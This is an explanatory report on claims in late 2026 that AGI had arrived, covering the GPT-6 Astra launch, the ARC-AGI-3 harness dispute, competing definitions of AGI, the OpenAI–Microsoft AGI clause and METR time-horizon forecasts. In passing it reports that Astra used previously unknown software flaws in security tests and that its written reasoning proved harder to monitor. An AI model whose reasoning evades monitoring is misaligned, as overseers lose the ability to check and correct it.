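# When AGI Might Arrive and How an AI Developer Would Plan for Its Economic and Scientific Impact

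## What was called AGI in 2026, and what remains to be forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above human level, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made AGI their stated goal. A company that expects to reach it has to plan how much computing power it will need, who may use the result, how to handle the effects on science and jobs, and where the money will go. Such a plan needs a date or a range of dates for AGI's arrival. Forecasting one became odder in September 2026, because some of the most prominent people in the industry said AGI had already arrived.

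OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra is a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write, reason and operate other software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the line quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but he left users to judge for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* by the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes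 that the launch materials don't formally claim AGI.

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reported that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's own chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Nvidia sells compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, so Huang had an obvious financial interest in the announcement, and the AI critic Gary Marcus immediately asked about it. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman the same thing in March, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Because he made both announcements within six months, the second is hard to treat as news.

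OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic. Shortly before Brockman's briefing, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance, though he allowed that it was "sort of" here, or close. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, asked two researchers about these remarks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed about the marketing and added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He was also confident that Astra would turn out to have trivial failings that an eight-year-old would avoid. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the claim was impossible to assess because nobody has a stable definition of AGI.

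That was the most common complaint. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that Marcus said Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and that Astra met one or two of the points on Marcus's own ten-point list. The AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either. Some outsiders accepted the label, though. The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accused Marcus of shifting the criteria for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester had written down its own criteria a year earlier, in August 2025, which Huang and Brockman had not done.

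### The ARC-AGI-3 result

Much of the argument was about one score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In these games, the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that humans can solve every game. Semafor reported that the top models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in spring 2026. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July.

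OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, gives two scores for the same model, 99.9% and 62.7%. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. Under it, the model loses its hidden reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own interface to carry the hidden reasoning forward and compress long sessions. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

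| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort barely matters in the right-hand column. With its memory intact, Astra scores 96.7% even at the lowest setting, 34 points above its best result without intact memory. The better run also cost less, $18,817 against $26,098. So for this model, a large part of what the standard harness measures is probably how well the model writes notes to itself.

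Both numbers are correct. The higher one better reflects what Astra can do in use, since people who use the model will normally let it remember what it just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, but according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it relies on documented features that any developer can call. The lower number is the fair one for comparing companies, or for comparing Astra with its predecessor. The most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, misled people because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it printed this comparison too. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

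The dispute soon became outdated in any case, because the benchmark no longer separated the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By mid-November, ARC Prize's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the harness.

ARC Prize says a perfect score does not prove AGI, and it said so when it launched the benchmark, before any system had scored well. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability, because they have deterministic rules and closed goals, whereas most real-world situations have neither. Walsh similarly argues that the games test how fast a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had made a broader objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival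 have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

Still, ARC Prize acknowledges that the result contradicted one of its predictions, that models might solve the games but would need far more moves than people do. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median among members of the public who finished the level. Beating it at unfamiliar puzzles is impressive, but a planner can infer very little from it about how Astra compares with a leading chemist at chemistry.

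### What the best models can do

Astra's other results are uneven. It works well as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. It fills in forms, lays out circuit boards and builds 3D scenes in professional software. During security tests it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240.

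Other scores in OpenAI's tables are much lower. Astra got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a business workflow from end to end. It got 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science evaluation. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of many benchmarks, the same as Sol, and found that Astra had got worse at scientific programming in Python and at reasoning over long documents.

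These figures are all for the September model. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken it, and developers have stronger systems that they have not released. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI credits its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, to an internal model more capable than Astra. By OpenAI's account, Astra only formalized and verified the proof afterwards. The Society sensibly warns that feats by several systems do not show that one system can do them all.

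### The label and the capability

Two questions have run together in all this, and a plan has to keep them apart.

One question is when people will widely call some system AGI, which depends on how they use the word. Brockman, Huang and Forrester already say AGI is here, while ARC Prize, Walsh and Marcus disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would put the date years earlier. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. No experiment will settle this, because the two men agree fairly well about what the machines do. Brockman later wrote that the era might have begun with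 "this model, the last one, or the next one".

The AGI label used to have legal consequences. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI could end certain payments, but an amendment in April 2026 removed that provision, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. The label still has some commercial importance because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer can reasonably leave questions about the label to its communications staff.

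The other question is when a system will outdo top human researchers at most of what they do. This one concerns the world, and people can check it task by task. Most of the large consequences hang on it too, since a system of that kind could do the work of whole research departments. The evidence from 2026 leaves it open. In parts of mathematics the best systems have produced results that specialists had not managed. Yet Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who has been using Astra, tells Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the scores on office and science tasks. OpenAI's leaders do not behave as though they had reached the end of anything either. The day before the launch Altman promised Axios (2026) "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". And forecasters kept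 revising their dates, enough for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours to produce an episode titled *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

Confusing the questions leads to mistakes whether or not a manager accepts the label. One who accepts it may budget as if research departments were about to lose their staff. One who rejects it because Astra fails at something a child can do may conclude, without justification, that nothing important is near.

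### How a forecast states a date

Nobody knows exactly when the second question will be resolved, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible date. They usually summarize it with the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median is convenient, but it leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

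Two forecasts with the same median can require a developer to plan very differently. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of the end of 2030 for AGI's arrival. The first puts a 5% chance on arrival by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2034. The second puts 25% on arrival by the end of 2027 but only 70% by the end of 2040. Under the first forecast, a developer can treat arrival by the end of 2027 as a remote contingency. Under the second, it has to prepare for that early arrival and also for a 30% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2040. A plan that suits the first forecast could bankrupt a company if the second is right.

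### Decisions that come before the date

A developer cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear. By launch day OpenAI had settled nothing about what AGI means, and it had already committed itself on chips, access and prices. The decisions that fall due early are roughly these:

- Which definition to plan by. It has to be one that somebody could check.
- What spread of dates to assume, and which new evidence should move it.
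- How much compute to buy, and how far ahead. Astra's initial training alone took more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Even so, OpenAI limited the first release partly to give itself time to add capacity, a spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.
- At what level of ability to add precautions, and who gets access. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, so OpenAI reserved its most advanced hacking skills for selected partners. It released the model even though tests had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.
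- How much computing power to set aside for science, and who checks what comes out.
- What to assume about jobs, wages and growth while the same model is superb at some office tasks and fails more than half of the workflows in AutomationBench.
- How to share the gains. Price is where this starts: Astra costs developers two and a half times as much as Sol for each token, the fragment of text by which OpenAI bills.

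## Choosing a definition that a plan can use

Two people coined the term AGI independently. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. Goertzel's book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in many contexts and learn to solve unfamiliar ones.

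Gubrud's description depends on whether a system can stand in for a person at work, and Goertzel's depends much more on whether it can learn. People still disagree about which of these to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the best-known definitions measure different quantities, so nobody should expect them to converge as evidence comes in. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked whether each family of definitions supports the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported it, those based on psychometrics or on learning new skills did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing workers was lacking. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve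 limited weight. But a developer that writes "when we reach AGI" into a plan without defining AGI will face the same disagreement about whether it has been reached.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth, the ability to do many kinds of work, and autonomy, the ability to do that work without a person directing every step. Both are sensible concerns for a company that has to plan its revenue and staffing.

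The word "most" makes the definition hard to apply. Suppose a company's AI outperforms people at 70% of all work tasks, but those tasks account for only 40% of all wages because the AI is weakest at the best-paid work. The company has AGI if "most" refers to the number of tasks, but not if it refers to the share of wages. The definition doesn't specify which measure to use, whether to include manual work, how much the AI may cost, or who judges whether it qualifies.

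Payroll data would be the most direct evidence that AGI has arrived, but employers adopt new technology slowly, so the data could lag years behind the capability. Test results arrive sooner, and OpenAI has a suitable test. GDPval, which it published in September 2025, covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the Astra announcement and the system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. The newsletter concedes that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI, since one-shot tasks fall well short of a job held for months. Still, GDPval is the score most relevant to OpenAI's own definition, and its absence is odd at a launch where the company's president welcomed the AGI era.

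An economic definition suits decisions that depend on how much paid work AI is actually doing, such as when to start sharing profits or supporting displaced workers. It is poorly suited to triggering steps that must be taken before AI is doing that work.

### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, presented in 2023, replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can handle. In Aguilera Briones's summary, the scale puts frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". The "Competent AGI" level matches most earlier uses of the term, and no public system had reached it. A planner can attach a different action to each level, which is safer than making the whole plan depend on one announcement.

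Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind when they did the work, propose a way to measure which rung a system is on. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, testers give a range of tasks to the system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's result is the percentage of those people it outperforms, so a system might beat 99% of them at reasoning and 30% at social cognition.

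Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark for AGI. They expect a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions. A sample of ordinary adults will contain few leading scientists, so this framework cannot be used to determine whether a system outperforms top researchers.

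They are stricter than most about who should judge. They want secret test questions and an independent third party to audit both the questions and the results. They also want testers to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. That would favor the harness that left Astra's memory intact in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. They admit the drawback that a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it.

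The larger problem is that many of the tests don't exist yet. As of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found big gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them. If they succeed, a profile would help a developer decide where to deploy a system. For example, a system with poor metacognition shouldn't give medical advice unsupervised, because it won't detect when a question is beyond its ability. The developer would still have to test the system in the actual workflow, as the framework's designers insist.

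### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do set a pass mark of 100% in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, who rejected the claims of September 2026, is one of the paper's many authors. The method comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Psychologists have spent more than a century analyzing which human test scores rise and fall together, and the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues score an AI on ten domains taken from this theory, each worth ten points.

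| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are long out of date, but comparing them is still informative. The total score more than doubled in two years, while the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, stayed at zero.

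Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities and give example tasks. Anyone can test a model for these abilities and add the best evaluations available at the time. This prevents a developer from simply training on a fixed list of questions, but it also means that two honest testers could give the same model different scores.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that its score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. The score compares an AI with a well-educated adult, who is not a good chemist, lawyer and programmer all at once. So a score of 100% would not mean a developer could do without its chemists, and a system that scores 80% might already be changing whole industries. The scores for individual domains are probably more useful for planning than the total. If the score for long-term memory storage rose well above zero, for instance, a developer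 should revisit any plan that assumes its AI can't learn on the job as a new employee does.

### How to average ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their total as an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain can make up for a very weak one. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage. In engineered systems, too, the weakest component often limits the whole. Fourati therefore thinks a single score should fall sharply when one essential ability is missing.

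Fourati therefore uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each out of 100, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Lowering p gives low scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all the scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/s over all the scores. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1 and calls the result an area-under-the-curve score.

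Take an invented system that scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in long-term memory storage:

- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82
- Geometric mean: (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 72
- Harmonic mean: 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 10 / 0.2 = 50
- Area-under-the-curve score: about 70

In the harmonic mean, the one weak domain adds 1/10 to the sum of reciprocals, as much as the nine strong domains combined. A system that scores 75 in every domain averages 75 on all four measures. The uneven system ranks above it on the arithmetic mean, 82 to 75, but below it on the other three.

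The choice also affects what developers work on. Raising the uneven system's memory score from 10 to 30 increases its arithmetic mean by only two points, to 84. Raising two of the strong domains from 90 to 100 has the same effect, so a team whose bonus depends on the arithmetic mean has little reason to fix the memory. The harmonic mean, however, would rise from 50 to 75 with the better memory.

Fourati's area-under-the-curve scores are 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, far below the published totals. They are less reliable than they look because both models have zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny constant, and its size greatly affects the result. Replacing the zero in the table's GPT-5 scores with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to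 choose between those two values. Fourati also points out that the area-under-the-curve scores are closer than the published totals to the same models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match.

Fourati and Hendrycks disagree only about how far a system still has to go, since a system that scores 100 in every domain gets 100 from every average. But if a plan calls for action at a score of 80, the uneven system triggers it under only one of the averages. It would be simpler to drop the less common averages and set two conditions, such as a mean of at least 80 and no domain below 50. How strict to make the second condition depends on whether something outside the model can compensate for the weakness. Files and notes can replace some of a model's missing memory,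 but it is hard to see what would replace missing reasoning.

### Milestones in AI research

The fourth kind of definition describes whose work an AI could take over. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasters use several such milestones, and three of them matter most for a developer's plan:

- An Automated Coder can do all of a leading developer's coding. The developer would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose the AI.
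- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do the rest of AI research too, including what the forecasters call research taste: choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A developer would choose it over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The 2025 model also counts a tie.)

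Only Top-Expert-Dominating AI is AGI in a demanding sense. The forecasters track the other two because each one changes how AI research proceeds afterwards.

A developer would also face different decisions at each milestone. With an Automated Coder, it might stop hiring engineers and spend the money on compute for experiments, because writing code would no longer hold it back. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, research could continue without any human understanding it, so the developer would have reason to tighten security and settle who may halt the work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would affect every profession, so the developer would need its plans for science, jobs and the sharing of gains ready by then. It shouldn't assume that this milestone follows automatically from the previous one, because the AI Futures Project calls its own translation from AI research ability to general ability "very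 rough".

The developer's own managers are the natural judges of whether coding is fully automated, because they see the work every day, but they also have the most at stake. Announcing the milestone could please investors or set off expensive precautions, so managers might be tempted to declare it too early or too late. The choice between the engineers and the AI is also hypothetical, because no company has to give up either.

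### When the definition carried money

AGI was a term in OpenAI and Microsoft's contracts for almost seven years. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", but Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The 36-page contract, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial, used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

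*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is at least measurable, but it is a strange measure of intelligence. OpenAI could pass the test by selling a narrow product to enough customers, or fail it after building a highly intelligent system and giving it away.

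In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on it:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to hosting the interface through which developers use it, would last until AGI.
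- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and would cover models built after AGI.

The companies had agreed that a panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* pointed out that the public still didn't know who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

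Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the deal, announcing the current terms in matching statements on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and stops paying OpenAI a revenue share.

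OpenAI's statement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was. According to Tech Trenches, Brockman confirmed this in September, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". His remark matches what the companies said about the payments. But it is less clear what happened to the rights over research methods, because OpenAI's statement mentions neither those rights nor the panel.

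The money involved helps explain why both companies might prefer a fixed end date. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft didn't separate OpenAI's revenue-share payments from its cloud bills. TechCrunch has put the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. At that rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion of sales, so a panel that verified AGI a year early or late could have moved billions of dollars. Lawyers can enforce an end date and a cap without having to define intelligence.

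### Four tests of a definition

The history of the clause suggests four tests for a definition. People should be able to observe whether a system meets it. Those who gain from a particular verdict should find the definition hard to game. Somebody should settle the wording before the results come in. And when a system meets the definition, a named person or body should be obliged to do something.

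While the clause was still in force, OpenAI set a goal that fails the third test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" at that point. The goal may motivate staff, but the company can hardly miss it, because it will decide what counts as success only when the date arrives.

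| Kind of definition | Observable? | Hard to game? | Fixed in advance? | Tied to an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Late, through payroll data | No, if the developer picks the tests | The wording is, the meaning of "most" isn't | Formerly, through the Microsoft contract |
| Graded (DeepMind) | Partly, until the missing tests exist | Yes, with secret tasks and outside auditors | The scale is, the pass mark isn't | Only if a planner adds one |
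| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, since testers can choose different tasks | Yes, at 100% | Only if a planner adds one |
| Operational (AI Futures Project) | Mostly by insiders | No, if managers judge their own company | Yes, in outline | Not by itself, but actions follow naturally |

None of the four definitions passes every test as it stands. The operational milestones are the best starting point for a developer because they describe changes in its own work that call for decisions. Their main defect is who judges whether they have been met, which a developer can fix. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result, who checks it from outside and who may revise it. A developer could answer those questions in writing before it builds the system.

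For the Automated Coder, the written rule might work like this. Each quarter, once a new model is complete, an outside auditor draws 300 tasks at random from the company's coding backlog. The AI does all of them alone, and engineers do the same tasks without AI. Reviewers who don't know which is which accept or reject each result. If the AI's acceptance rate is at least as high as the engineers' for two quarters in a row, the board has 30 days to decide on hiring, compute and security. Any change to the rule applies only from the following quarter.

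With 300 tasks and an acceptance rate near 80%, luck alone can move each rate by four or five percentage points in either direction, so the rule requires two quarters. A more serious weakness is that a backlog of separate tasks captures little of engineers' work in maintaining systems for years and deciding what is worth building. The auditor should therefore include some projects that last for weeks, even if the cost forces a smaller sample.

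## Estimating arrival from measured progress

The most direct way for a developer to estimate when a milestone such as the Automated Coder will arrive is to measure how fast AI has been improving and extrapolate. Ordinary benchmarks are bad for this because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace each test, and their scores can't be compared with those on the harder test that replaces it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by measuring every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

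### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

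METR then paid people, who averaged about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable time.

Next, each AI model attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

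P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with an h of 8 hours and a β of 1 should pass 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

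The horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, though people often think it means how long an AI can work unattended. An AI typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. With a 50% horizon, the AI's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

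### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its task set, expanding it to 228 tasks, and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was still about seven months (196 days) over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The faster recent trend was partly due to the new tasks, since the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days on the old set. The revision lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

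The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In the January revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

The range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. A research note from March (METR, 2026) showed that the curve can behave oddly near the edge of the data. A METR researcher altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the record strictly better,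 yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the horizon to about 7 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error range for Astra and notes that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

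Errors in the human times mostly affect the horizons rather than the doubling time, which helps with forecasting. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

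### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the forecast takes one line:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. If an AI has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about one working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of 667, or about 9.4 doublings. That would take 38 months at four months per doubling and 66 months at seven.

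Doublings may also get faster, for instance because AI speeds up AI research, as the AI Futures Model assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so 9.4 doublings take about 25 months instead of 38. The total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. A planner who assumes even a mild speed-up of this kind is therefore assuming a date by which AI can do tasks of any length. That may be plausible, since somebody who can run a one-year project can often run a ten-year one.

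Astra's horizon of one work week, or 40 hours, implies an earlier arrival. It is presumably a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in the original study, it is 8 hours.

| Present horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 4 and then 10% faster each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (80%) | 9.4 | 38 | 66 | 25 |
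| 8 hours (80%, estimated for Astra) | 8.0 | 32 | 56 | 23 |
| 40 hours (50%, Astra) | 5.6 | 23 | 40 | 18 |

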